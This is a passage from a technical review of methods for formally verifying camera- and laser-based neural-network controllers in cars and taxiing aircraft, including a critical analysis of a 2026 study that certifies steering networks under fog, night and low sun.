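### Later work on the same corner

Even with Verisig 2.0, full scans remain out of reach, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid modelling each ray.

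*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) again uses the same equations of motion and 21 rays. For perception, a network and a filter estimate the car's heading error and its distance from a reference line. The controller is a simple rule, not a network, and steers fully left or fully right depending on the sign of the combined error.

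Geng and colleagues replace the laser formula with a statistical limit on the estimation error. The basic method, conformal prediction, sorts the errors from past runs. With 1,000 past errors, a new run from the same distribution has at least a 95% chance of an error no larger than the 951st smallest. Most large errors occur near the corner, so a single limit for the whole course would be too loose on the straights. They therefore divide the course into up to nine regions, each with its own limit, and split the permitted 5% chance of exceeding a limit among them. They pass these limits to Verisig, which computes where the car can go.

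The car starts in a 0.2 by 1 metre box and drives for 50 steps, or five seconds. With nine regions, the computed set stays 21 centimetres away from the walls, which would not satisfy the 30-centimetre requirement of 2020. A comparable method whose limits depend on time instead of position reached 20 centimetres.

The steering rule creates many branches, because the tool has to follow both full left and full right whenever the error might have either sign. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches to keep the number manageable, but this enlarges the reachable set. With at most 25 branches per step, the proof took 49 hours and the verified distance was only 9 centimetres. With 100 branches, it took 109 hours and reached 21 centimetres. Allowing 500 branches tripled the time without increasing the distance.

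This guarantee is weaker than the 2020 proofs because it allows a 5% chance that the car leaves the computed set. But it can include sensor faults that nobody knows how to write as a formula, provided the recorded runs contain them. If those runs come from a corridor without shiny surfaces, the limits do not apply in a corridor with shiny surfaces.

Other studies change what the proof covers. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) splits a track into segments, so that results for single corners can be combined into results for longer routes. In *Case Study: Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System* (2024), a small robot with a neural network controller and a laser scanner uses a tool called POLAR-Express to compute its reachable set as it drives.

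*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) covers the widest range of courses. It trains a network to estimate the states from which a racing car can still avoid the track boundaries, using 20 tracks at speeds of up to 10 m/s for training and three more tracks for testing. The network receives a bird's-eye image of the track because a laser scan does not show enough of what lies behind a sharp turn. In a test with a real model car, the learned estimate served as a safety filter for a badly tuned controller, which had three collisions in its first lap without the filter. The car first had to drive a slow lap to map the track, and a motion-capture system tracked its position because position estimates from its own scanner drifted badly at higher speeds. Because the safety estimate is learned, good results on the three test tracks do not prove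 that the car is safe on another track.

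## How can a camera's view be written into a proof?

A verifier can calculate a laser scan from the car's position, but not a camera picture, because the picture also depends on paint, shadows, dirt on the lens and the height of the sun. The verifier therefore has no ready-made set of camera inputs to start from.

Many verifiers instead take one recorded picture and let every pixel vary by a small amount. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a painted line has brightness 0.9 and the asphalt has brightness 0.4. An allowance of 0.02 per pixel covers a little camera noise but not dusk, which darkens the whole picture by much more. With an allowance of 0.25, the line and the asphalt can both have brightness 0.65, so no controller could steer by the line and the proof fails. Movement causes the same problem. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers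 via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, point out that a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, so an allowance large enough to cover it would be too loose to prove anything.

### An aircraft that follows a painted line

Much of the research on this problem uses the same test case, an aircraft that taxis by camera. TaxiNet is the perception network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. The task is the same as lane-keeping in a slow car. As in the car that Hsieh and colleagues studied, the network only estimates cross-track error and heading error, and a conventional program steers the aircraft.

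Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied a 24-layer version that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels (*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, 2023). On 11,108 test images, its estimates were off by an average of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used a much smaller network for the same task on a runway. Its input is an 8 by 16 greyscale image from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s in a flight simulator. Both networks are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still build on the methods for checking them.

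### A network that draws the runway

Katz and colleagues trained a second network, the generator, to produce the pictures the camera would take. They used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which another network learns to tell the generator's pictures from real ones, while the generator learns to make pictures that the other network classifies as real. They trained the GAN on 10,000 pictures taken along 200 metres of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres off the centre line and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it.

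The generator receives the aircraft's position $p$ and heading $\theta$, plus two random numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$. The random numbers are there to cover differences between pictures taken at the same $p$ and $\theta$, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Katz and colleagues then fed the generator's output directly into the controller:

$$(p, \theta, z_1, z_2)\ \to\ \text{image}\ \to\ (\hat p, \hat\theta)\ \to\ \phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

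Here $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$ are the network's estimates, in metres and degrees, and $\phi$ is the steering angle in degrees. The combined network has four inputs with known ranges instead of 128 pixels, so existing tools can handle it.

They divided the states into 16,384 cells of about 17 centimetres by half a degree, as in the earlier work on collision advice for pilots. Because steering is continuous, the verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle in each cell, over all permitted random numbers, instead of a list of possible actions. They proved that an aircraft that starts anywhere on the 20-metre-wide runway stays on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The proof failed for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which probably have no time to turn back.

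A second calculation started with every position on the runway and heading errors of up to 10 degrees. The reachable set shrank to a small region around the centre line and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so the aircraft stays in that region however long it taxis.

The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose a way to measure how much it matters. They compute the distance from each training picture to the closest picture the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black, or all 128 pixels by about 0.09 each. Using this measure, they found that one of their two candidate generators drew only the gaps between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on that generator would have left out every picture with a dash, so they used the other one.

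Even the better generator often produced pictures with visible flaws when its random numbers were near the ends of their −1 to 1 range. Katz and colleagues noticed this in their first verification results and narrowed the range to −0.8 to 0.8, which removes 36% of the combinations. They report that this hardly affected the match with the training pictures. But their measure of that match uses only pictures from those same 200 metres, and it doesn't show whether the controller reacts to the remaining differences. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

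### How often the controller acts

Like the highway simulator, the taxiing proof models motion in time steps, so the aircraft changes heading only at the end of each step. A real aircraft turns while it rolls, and the difference grows the longer the controller holds each command.

The published steering formula is simple enough to test this by hand, assuming small angles and perfect estimates. With one command per second, each command reduces the error to about 79% of its previous size according to the step formula, and to 77% in continuous motion. With one command every five seconds, the step formula still predicts that errors shrink by about a third per command, but in continuous motion they grow by about 30%, and the aircraft swings further and further to either side.

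In continuous time, the aircraft is stable only if the controller acts at least every 4.5 seconds, whereas the step formula allows intervals of up to 6.8 seconds. Such long intervals are unrealistic for a taxiing aircraft, but the limit depends on speed and falls to 2.3 seconds at 10 m/s. A proof with a fixed time step therefore holds for that command rate and that speed, and the description of the operating domain should include both.

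### Driving pictures, clean and altered

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied a similar idea to cars. They recorded pictures and steering commands while the CARLA driving simulator's autopilot drove round a single-lane track. They reduced the pictures to 80 by 64 greyscale pixels and trained two steering networks, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18.

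Parameshwaran and Wang used a variational autoencoder instead of a GAN. Its encoder compresses each picture to eight numbers, and its decoder redraws the picture from them. Pictures that call for similar steering tend to get similar numbers. They grouped the pictures by steering command and enclosed each group's numbers in a shape with flat faces. They then attached the decoder to the steering network and checked whether every point in each shape led to a command in the right range.

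The verification covered five conditions. Two require the network to steer left on pictures of left turns and right on pictures of right turns. The other three require the steering command to stay within a narrower band on pictures of moderate left turns, nearly straight driving and moderate right turns.

To test altered pictures, they changed the brightness by a random factor or added vertical motion blur, which smears each pixel over its neighbours. For each kind and strength of change, they trained a new autoencoder on both clean and altered pictures. The table shows how many of the five conditions held.

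| Pictures | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 5 |
| Brightness 80% to 120% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 60% to 140% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 50% to 150% | not reported | 3 |
| Blur over 1 or 2 pixels | 5 | 5 |
| Blur over 3 or 4 pixels | 4 | 5 |
| Blur over 5 or 6 pixels | not reported | 5 |

Both networks passed every check on clean pictures. NvidiaNet began to fail at the mildest change in brightness, while ResNet18 failed only at the strongest. All five failures were on right turns. In four of them, the steering command fell outside the narrow band for moderate right turns, which might only mean the car steers slightly too much or too little. The fifth is more serious because ResNet18 could steer left on a picture of a right turn.

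Almost every successful check took less than a second. Checking the brightness changes directly on the 5,120 pixels took three to five seconds, which is still feasible, and gave the same answers for the two left-right conditions.

Parameshwaran and Wang prove that checking the combined network is equivalent to checking the steering network on all pictures the decoder can draw from a group. The proof doesn't cover real pictures. For these, they assume that redrawing a picture changes the steering command by only about 1%.

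The grouping is also questionable. The paper describes labelling the pictures with the autopilot's commands, but it defines a group by the steering network's own output. If the pictures were sorted by that definition, a picture of a right turn on which the network steers left would go into the left-turn group, where the network's error would count as correct.

The study has no equations of motion, so it covers only single commands, not where the car goes. Parameshwaran and Wang plan to add the car's motion in later work.

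### One picture for each position

The random numbers in a GAN make closed-loop proofs harder. They have no physical meaning, so nobody knows how wide their range needs to be, and a cautious engineer chooses a wide one. The verifier then has to cover many images that the camera would never take.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, left out the random numbers, so their network generates exactly one image for each state. They call it a world model, though that term usually means a network that predicts the next image from earlier ones. Theirs generates only the current view, and they compute the next state from known equations of motion.

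They trained the image-drawing model to be accurate in the parts of a picture that most affect the controller's command. To find those parts, they blanked out one patch at a time and recorded how much the command changed, then gave the pixels that mattered more weight in training. They also added a second penalty for cases where the controller responded differently to the drawn picture and the real one.

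In their driving test, a car in CARLA approaches a stopped vehicle and brakes by camera. With distance $d$, speed $v$ and brake command $u$ between 0 and 1, each tenth of a second changes the state to

$$d' = d - 0.1\,v, \qquad v' = \max\big(0,\ v - 0.1\,(k u + a_0)\big)$$

where $k$ is the strength of the brakes and $a_0$ a constant deceleration. The car starts 6 to 8 metres away at about 6 m/s. Over two seconds it must never hit the vehicle, and at the end it must be no more than 3.5 metres from it. Full braking from 8 metres would therefore fail, because the car would stop too early.

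Geng and colleagues verified ten boxes of starting states with their own model and with a GAN. The safety margin in the table is the smaller of two distances: the closest approach to the vehicle and the room left below 3.5 metres at the end.

| | GAN | One picture per state |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the brake command | 0.123 | 0.025 |
| Average deviation from the drive with real pictures, as a share of the state range | 5.3% | 4.5% |
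| Average uncertainty in the safety margin | 1.83 m | 0.48 m |
| Time per box | 1.16 s | 0.65 s |

Removing the random numbers makes the computed margin almost four times as precise, but the simulated drives match the real ones only slightly better. The proof concerns the car with the drawn pictures, as Geng and colleagues state in their problem definition. A deviation of 4.5% is small for a car with plenty of room, but could matter for one that stops just short of the vehicle.

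The choice of tool affects the result about as much as the choice of model. On a similar set of boxes, plain intervals left an uncertainty of 1.96 metres and took 0.13 seconds per box. A method based on star sets, which track relations between quantities, reduced the uncertainty to 0.21 metres but took 149 seconds.

Most of the excess comes from the picture, so Geng and colleagues also changed how they split starting boxes. They try halving the box along each state variable, simulate a run from the middle of each half, and compare the controller's commands. They then split the box along the variable for which the commands differ most. On CartPole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, this reduced the share of starting states left undecided from 22% to 8% in the same computing time.

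A model that generates one image per state can represent only one set of conditions, so it cannot produce both a sunny and an overcast view at the same distance from the same vehicle. Katz and colleagues added random numbers to capture this variation. A compromise would be to give the model inputs with a physical meaning, such as daylight brightness, whose range an engineer can look up.

### Counting the network's mistakes

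There is no need to generate images if the network's error rates are known. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced both the camera and TaxiNet with measured error rates. They sorted the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three directions, ran the network on all 11,108 test images and counted how often it gave each answer. The table shows the counts for heading.

| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
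|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The network tends to estimate the aircraft's heading as further left than it really is, perhaps because of where the camera sits. The controller then steers right when it shouldn't.

Each round of the model has three stages. The program draws an estimate according to the error rates, the controller chooses to turn left, turn right or go straight, and the aircraft moves to a new band or direction. PRISM, a tool for probabilistic systems, adds up the probabilities of all the ways to fail.

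We can work out the first two rounds by hand from the published rates. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, has a 27% chance of turning right by mistake. In the model, it then points right and is one band to the right of the centre. From there, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again and exceeding the heading limit. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 1% chance of failure after two commands.

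Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks the activity of neurons in the network's last layers for patterns typical of large errors. If a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row it stops or switches to a safe mode. About 82% of the pictures passed, and the network was more accurate on those. The lower error rates reduce the chance of failure after two commands to about 0.4%.

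The guard may be less reliable than this suggests, because the model assumes that each new picture succeeds or fails independently. Under that assumption, three failures in a row have a probability of only 0.6%, but on a real taxiway, a shadow that spoils one picture will often spoil the next.

This method works for a network of any size, because the table depends only on the number of bands and directions. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for 30 rounds. But the result covers only the recorded error rates, not the camera or the network itself. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are representative and that conditions do not change. Rates measured in bright light, for example, need not hold in the dark. They call relaxing these assumptions an important and challenging task.

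Rates estimated from a finite sample are also uncertain. None of the 2,101 pictures of an aircraft pointing left led to the answer "right", but by the usual statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed confidence intervals for the failure probabilities. They could do this for only four rounds within two hours, and they left out mistakes that never occurred in the data.

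### How wrong may the network be?

Hsieh and colleagues instead started by computing how wrong the estimates can be without endangering the car, then measured how often the real network stays within that limit. They tested a simulated electric car that finds its lane with a network called LaneNet. They divided the states within 1.2 metres of the lane centre and 15 degrees of its direction into up to 160 cells.

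For each cell, the researchers compared LaneNet's estimates with the true values and fitted a linear formula that predicts its typical estimate, including any constant bias. An optimiser then looked for the estimate nearest to the typical one that would make the car's tracking error grow in the next step. The tracking error is a single number that combines the car's distance from the lane centre with its heading error. All estimates closer to the typical one are safe and form a disc around it. A program checker confirmed that the control code keeps the tracking error from growing for any estimate in the disc.

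The pictures came from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. In some of the smallest cells, more than 90% of LaneNet's estimates fell inside the disc. When the researchers tested only on two-lane roads, these percentages rose because the estimates varied less. Engineers can therefore use the same calculation to find which restriction of the operating domain would help most.

In a band of cells through the middle of the lane, almost no estimates fell inside the disc. When the car is exactly centred and points straight ahead, its tracking error is zero and any error in the estimate makes it grow, so the disc shrinks to a point. The proof therefore doesn't cover the states in this band. Hsieh and colleagues consider this harmless, plausibly, because the car is then where it should be. A less strict condition, such as keeping the tracking error below a fixed limit, might cover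 these states.

They found the same pattern with a farm robot that drives between rows of maize or tobacco with only 23 centimetres of room on either side. The pictures came from fields at five stages of growth.

The proof assumes that the car's perception always stays inside the discs. Even at 90%, one picture in ten breaks this assumption. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the percentage as a probability of safety, since nobody knows how often each situation occurs in real traffic.

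### Computing the picture from geometry

Estornell and colleagues avoid learned pictures and measured errors altogether. They cut a scene into separate objects and describe how each one moves in the picture when the state changes. Each object has a mask, which records how much of every pixel the object covers. For a single object in front of a background, the brightness of a pixel is

$$y = (1 - \alpha)\,y_0 + \alpha\,y_1$$

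where $y_0$ is the background, $y_1$ the object and $\alpha$ the share of the pixel that the object covers. If asphalt has brightness 0.4 and a painted line 0.9, a pixel half covered by the line has brightness 0.65. As the line moves sideways, $\alpha$ changes, and so does the brightness.

For a range of movements, a tool called DeepG finds two linear formulas for each pixel that bound every value it can take. The method combines the formulas of all objects and passes the result through the controller with a modified version of CROWN. The equations of motion then give the next set of states. Because the formulas depend on the movement, they exclude most of the impossible images that independent limits on each pixel would allow.

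They tested the method on three standard control exercises, none involving a vehicle: CartPole, a pendulum and Acrobot (a chain of two swinging arms). Computing the limits for one colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot. The reachable sets stayed useful for several steps and then widened. They widened faster for the largest pictures, but each picture size had its own controller, so size may not be the only reason.

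The guarantee is sound for the program that draws the scene, whereas none of the learned models can offer a sound guarantee for a camera. Extending the guarantee to a real camera would require showing that the drawing program is accurate enough. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge this and consider their method best suited to training in simulation. The method also requires a scene that separates cleanly into objects. The exercises use flat drawings seen from the side, whereas on a road every lane marking changes shape and size as the car approaches.

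Their formulas can include light as well as movement. A pixel of brightness $y$ becomes $\psi y + \varphi$, where $\psi$ changes the contrast and $\varphi$ the brightness. Their experiments do not include these changes. Such a formula could describe an evenly darker road at dusk. Fog hides distant paint more than near paint, so a single pair of values would not fit a whole lane marking. Ghalan and colleagues instead blend a clear and a foggy picture taken from the same spot.

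## Do proofs for fog, night and low sun carry from one road to another?

Ghalan and colleagues certified a clear-weather network for fog on a simulated highway. They trained a second network in the same way for another simulated road, but it left its lane in fog on every lap, and the verifier could not certify it. In their September 2026 preprint, they attribute the difference to the roads. Their evidence supports part of this claim, but the two networks differed in more than the road.

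### Two roads and four networks

Both roads come from the CARLA simulator. The highway is a loop that the car drives in both directions. The other road, which Ghalan and colleagues call an urban arterial, is a 2.3-kilometre lap with tighter corners. A conventional controller drives the car through the arterial's two intersections, which are not included in the measurements. The car, a Tesla Model 3, travels at a constant 8.94 m/s (20 mph). Five times a second, the network receives a picture from the front camera and outputs a steering angle.

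Each road has a clear-weather network, trained only in clear weather, and a four-condition network, trained in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. At night, the headlights brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the rest get darker. In low sun, the hills put the whole road in shadow and the headlights stay off. On the arterial, low sun changes the picture more than fog or night does.

Bound propagation works best on small networks, which are hard to train well. The researchers therefore first trained a large "teacher" network to imitate a conventional path-following controller. Whenever the teacher strayed from the lane, the controller supplied the correct steering for that position, and the researchers added the example to the training data. Small "student" networks, the only ones that need to be verified, then learned from the teacher and went through similar rounds of correction.

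The highway students have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons. The arterial students have 50,944 and 101,888, because they could not stay in their lane with a smaller image. The larger network in each pair is the four-condition one. The researchers enlarged their networks by widening the layers, since adding layers made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as loose for the same number of neurons.

### A dial between two pictures

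For each recorded camera position $p$, the simulator renders one clear picture and one in the degraded condition. The verifier then considers every blend of the two:

$$x_p(s) = x_p^{\text{clear}} + s\,\big(x_p^{\text{cond}} - x_p^{\text{clear}}\big), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

At $s = 0$ the picture is clear, and at $s = 1$ it shows the full fog, night or low sun. If a lane marking has brightness 0.9 in the clear picture and 0.7 in the foggy one, it has brightness 0.8 at $s = 0.5$. On the highway, the network takes 7,056 colour values as input, but all of them depend on the single number $s$.

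The idea has precedents. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) adds layers in front of a network to turn a setting such as brightness or contrast into a changed picture, so existing verifiers can bound the network's output over a range of settings. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, drew a straight line between a clear and a foggy picture of a handwritten digit and treated each point on it as a different amount of fog. Ghalan and colleagues use such a line for driving and take the pictures at both ends from the simulator.

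The method needs a simulator because a real car cannot take two pictures from exactly the same spot in different weather. The public dataset ACDC pairs pictures of the same scenes in good and bad conditions, but the pictures in each pair come from separate drives, so the viewpoint and other details also differ. Rain was unusable even in the simulator, CARLA, because it draws rain with a random element that changes over time.

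To bound the steering, the researchers used CROWN, with the range of $s$ cut into sixteen pieces at each position.

### How much steering error fits in the lane

A car centred in its lane has 0.668 metres of room on each side. Suppose the steering is off by a constant angle $\Delta\delta$, in radians. A car with speed $v$ and wheelbase $L$ then turns away from its proper direction at a rate of $v\,\Delta\delta/L$, so after $t$ seconds its heading is off by

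$$\Delta\psi(t) = \frac{v\,\Delta\delta}{L}\,t$$

For small angles, the car drifts sideways at a speed of $v\,\Delta\psi$. Adding up this drift over $T$ seconds gives the offset

$$y(T) = \int_0^T v\,\Delta\psi(t)\,dt = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

Setting the offset to 0.668 metres and solving for the steering error gives the limit. The wheelbase is 3.005 metres, and Ghalan and colleagues set $T$ to 1.85 seconds:

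$$\Delta\delta_{\max} = \frac{2 \times 3.005 \times 0.668}{8.94^2 \times 1.85^2} \approx 0.0147 \text{ radians} \approx 0.84^\circ$$

The network expresses steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the limit on its output is 0.84/70, or 0.0120.

$T$ is the least certain of these numbers. The researchers fitted it to the steering bias at which highway laps began to fail. They report that every highway verdict stays the same over a range of $T$ whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. This range includes the roughly 1.5 seconds human drivers take to react to a surprise. The formula squares $T$, so the limit varies almost threefold over this range. The good and bad highway cases are therefore far apart, so the fit did not have to be precise.

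The formula also squares the speed, and the highway certificates apply to a car driving at 20 mph. At 30 m/s (about 67 mph), a more usual highway speed, the same calculation allows an error of only 0.07 degrees.

### From one picture to a whole lap

At each position, the verifier bounds the deviation $\Delta_p(s)$, which is the steering on the blended picture minus the steering on the clear one. It then averages the deviations over all $P$ positions of the lap. The network passes if

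$$\left|\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \Delta_p(s_p)\right| \le 0.0120 \quad \text{for all } s_1, \dots, s_P \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The arterial has 133 positions about 14 metres apart, one for every eight commands. Each position has its own strength $s_p$, so the fog may be thick at one and absent at the next.

Allowing all these combinations adds very little computation. Each strength appears in only one term of the sum, so the largest possible average is the average of the largest deviations. The verifier can therefore treat each position separately. With 133 positions and sixteen pieces each, it does 2,128 small calculations, so the whole bound takes only minutes to compute.

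Brief errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, while an error that keeps its direction adds up.

### What the drives and the verifier found

The researchers drove three laps for each combination of network, road and condition. The table gives the largest distance from the lane centre, which must not exceed 0.668 metres, and the verification result.

| Network | Condition | Highway: largest offset | Highway: verifier | Arterial: largest offset | Arterial: verifier |
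|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-weather | Clear | 0.28 m | nothing to prove | 0.42 m | nothing to prove |
| Clear-weather | Fog | 0.40 m | certified | left its lane | not certified |
| Clear-weather | Night | left its lane | not certified | left its lane | not certified |
| Clear-weather | Low sun | left its lane | not certified | left its lane | not certified |
| Four-condition | Clear | 0.12 m | nothing to prove | 0.40 m | nothing to prove |
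| Four-condition | Fog | 0.11 m | certified | 0.59 m | not certified |
| Four-condition | Night | 0.26 m | certified | 0.30 m | not certified |
| Four-condition | Low sun | 0.16 m | certified | 0.67 m | certified |

In clear weather, the deviation is zero by definition, which leaves six informative cases for each road. The verifier's results match the drives in all six cases on the highway and in four on the arterial. No certified network left its lane, and both mismatches came from the four-condition network, which drove safely in fog and at night without being certified.

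In low sun on the arterial, the four-condition network was certified with its whole margin of 0.67 metres used up. The steering limit assumes that the car starts in the centre of the lane, but even in clear weather this network strayed up to 0.40 metres from it. Ghalan and colleagues deliberately certify only the additional error that low sun causes, and rely on the clear-weather drives to show how well the network steers to begin with. A cautious engineer could subtract the 0.40 metres first, which would leave 0.27 metres for the effect of the light and lower the steering limit from 0.84 to 0.34 degrees.

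### Safe on every lap, but not certified

The two disagreements on the arterial arise because a simulated lap has the same fog strength everywhere, whereas the proof allows the strength to differ at each position.

Suppose a road has only two positions. At the first, thin fog pushes the steering left by 1.5 times the limit and thick fog has no effect. At the second, thick fog pushes it left by the same amount and thin fog has no effect. If the fog is thin at both positions, or thick at both, the average push is 0.75 times the limit. If the fog is thin at the first position and thick at the second, the average is 1.5 times the limit.

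No single strength of fog or darkness pushes the four-condition network's average past the limit, which is consistent with the clean drives. But the researchers found patterns of changing strength that push the average to 1.18 times the limit in fog and, in the opposite direction, 1.21 times the limit at night. They computed these values by running the network on the blended pictures, so the patterns are true counterexamples to the claim, and no sound method, however precise, could have certified the network. No drive in CARLA could have found these patterns, because CARLA's weather settings apply to the whole road at once.

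Both results depend on the 1.85 seconds fitted on the highway. If errors on the arterial lasted 1.68 seconds or less, neither pattern would exceed the limit. At the human reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the two averages would be about 0.78 and 0.80 of the limit. The claim that the verdicts hold over a wide range of $T$ applies only to the highway and would be false for these two cases on the arterial.

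### Failures at intermediate strength

The clear-weather network on the arterial produced the most surprising numbers. The table gives its average steering deviation as a share of the limit, with the same strength applied along the whole road.

| Condition | At full strength | At the worst strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at $s = 0.41$ |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at $s = 0.60$ |

An engineer who checked only the fully degraded images would have certified the network for both conditions. On the highway, no intermediate level of degradation was worse than full degradation.

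A network can react more strongly to a partial change because its neurons switch on at different points. Suppose the deviation is

$$\Delta(s) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 0.4)$$

It rises to 0.4 at $s = 0.4$, where the second neuron switches on, and then falls to −0.2 at $s = 1$. The function is linear between switching points, so its values at 0, 0.4 and 1 are enough to find the maximum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) turns this into an exact method for any line segment between two inputs of a ReLU network. The method often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 neurons, so it might replace the sixteen approximate bounds per position with exact values. In a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, it found a band of distances with the advice "strong left" inside a longer stretch of "weak left". Evenly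 spaced test points had missed this band.

The clear-weather network left the arterial lane on every lap in fog and low sun. Ghalan and colleagues use the intermediate strengths to explain this, but those laps were driven at full strength. The car never met fog of strength 0.41, and in full-strength fog it left the lane even though its average deviation was 0.69 of the limit. The clear-weather network on the highway seems similar in low sun, since its average passed the limit only under a changing pattern of strengths. The verifier was right not to certify these networks, but the failures it found are not the ones that happened on the road. The researchers plan to test driving at intermediate strengths but have not yet done so.

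### What the average hides

A rough calculation shows how a car can leave its lane while its average stays within the limit. A car that drives once around a loop turns through 360 degrees in total. The 133 positions on the arterial cover about 1.9 kilometres. To make a full turn over that distance, the car needs an average steering angle of about 0.57 degrees:

$$\frac{2\pi \times 3.005}{1900} \approx 0.0099 \text{ radians} \approx 0.57^\circ$$

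A network that steered perfectly in clear weather but kept the wheels straight in any fog would have an average deviation of 0.57 degrees, or 0.68 of the limit. It would pass the test, even though in fog it would leave the road at the first corner. The real network's figure in full fog, 0.69 of the limit, is almost the same. That may be a coincidence, but the figure is no evidence that the network was still following the road.

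The errors cancel completely on a road with as many left turns as right turns. CARLA's *Maps and navigation* describes the highway on the first map as a figure of eight, and over a full lap of such a road, the average deviation of the network that never steers in fog would be zero.

Averaging over every 1.85-second stretch instead of the whole lap would reject this network while still allowing brief errors. But 1.85 seconds covers only about nine commands, so positions would have to be recorded much more often than once every eight commands.

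The recorded pictures are also limited because they show the road only from the positions where they were taken. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this among the structural reasons why results from recorded pictures differ from results in actual drives. Recorded pictures test a driving system in situations an expert got into, but on the road the system must handle situations it created itself. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) calls one likely result a snowball effect, in which deviations too small to matter over four seconds grow into failures on drives of several minutes.

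Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues found the same in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), which compared the two kinds of test on three public networks that only steer, using more than 700 simulated scenarios. Every large error on recorded pictures led to a severe safety violation when the network drove. But many violations came from errors that looked small on the pictures and built up over time. The researchers also looked for conditions under which the two tests reliably agree, and found none with a probability of agreement above 71%. The perfect agreement on the highway in the 2026 study is therefore encouraging but unusual, and it comes from only six cases on the road used to fit $T$.

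### A blended picture is not thinner fog

Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) gives the standard formula, known as Koschmieder's law, for the brightness $I$ of a pixel in fog:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $J$ is the brightness in clear air, $A$ the glow of the fog, $d$ the distance to the object and $\beta$ the density of the fog. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's own light that gets through. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which $t$ drops to 5%, about $3/\beta$.

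In a blend of strength $s$, the share of the object's light in the pixel is $1 - s + s\,t$. This share never falls below $1 - s$, however far away the object is, whereas in uniform fog it falls towards zero with distance. The next table compares the two for a dense fog with a visibility of 50 metres. The last column shows a thinner fog that matches the half-and-half blend at 10 metres.

| Distance | Full fog | Half-and-half blend | Thinner fog |
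|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 77% | 77% |
| 20 m | 30% | 65% | 60% |
| 50 m | 5% | 52% | 28% |
| 100 m | 0.2% | 50% | 8% |

The blend imitates thinner fog fairly well close to the car, but at 100 metres it shows the road more than six times as clearly as that fog would. How much this matters depends on how far ahead the network's input extends. The students receive a tight crop of the picture around the lane markings, which may include little of the distant road.

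Ghalan and colleagues tried using Koschmieder's law to model fog. It reproduced the fog in the CARLA simulator quite well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in brightness on the road. But the network reacted far more strongly to the pictures made with the formula than to CARLA's own fog, and formulas for night had the same problem. They concluded that a picture can look like fog without making the network steer as it does in fog, and dropped the formula.

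This is a good reason to take the two end pictures from the simulator, but the researchers did not report the same test for the blends in between, so we don't know whether the blends are realistic. They could render thinner fog from the same positions and compare the network's steering with its steering on the blends. Until someone does this, the failure at strength 0.41 has been shown only on blended pictures and may not occur in any real fog. The average there also exceeds the limit by only 1%, so reducing $T$ from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would remove the failure.

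The failure in low sun is much larger, but the blend is also less realistic there. As the sun sets behind a hill, the shadow moves across the road, so part of the lane is bright while the rest is dark. A blend darkens the whole lane at once, so the certificates for low sun don't cover a lane partly in shadow. Such a lane could easily mislead a network that looks for bright lines.

### Does the road make the difference?

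Both kinds of network were harder to certify for fog on the arterial than on the highway. Ghalan and colleagues considered several explanations other than the road.

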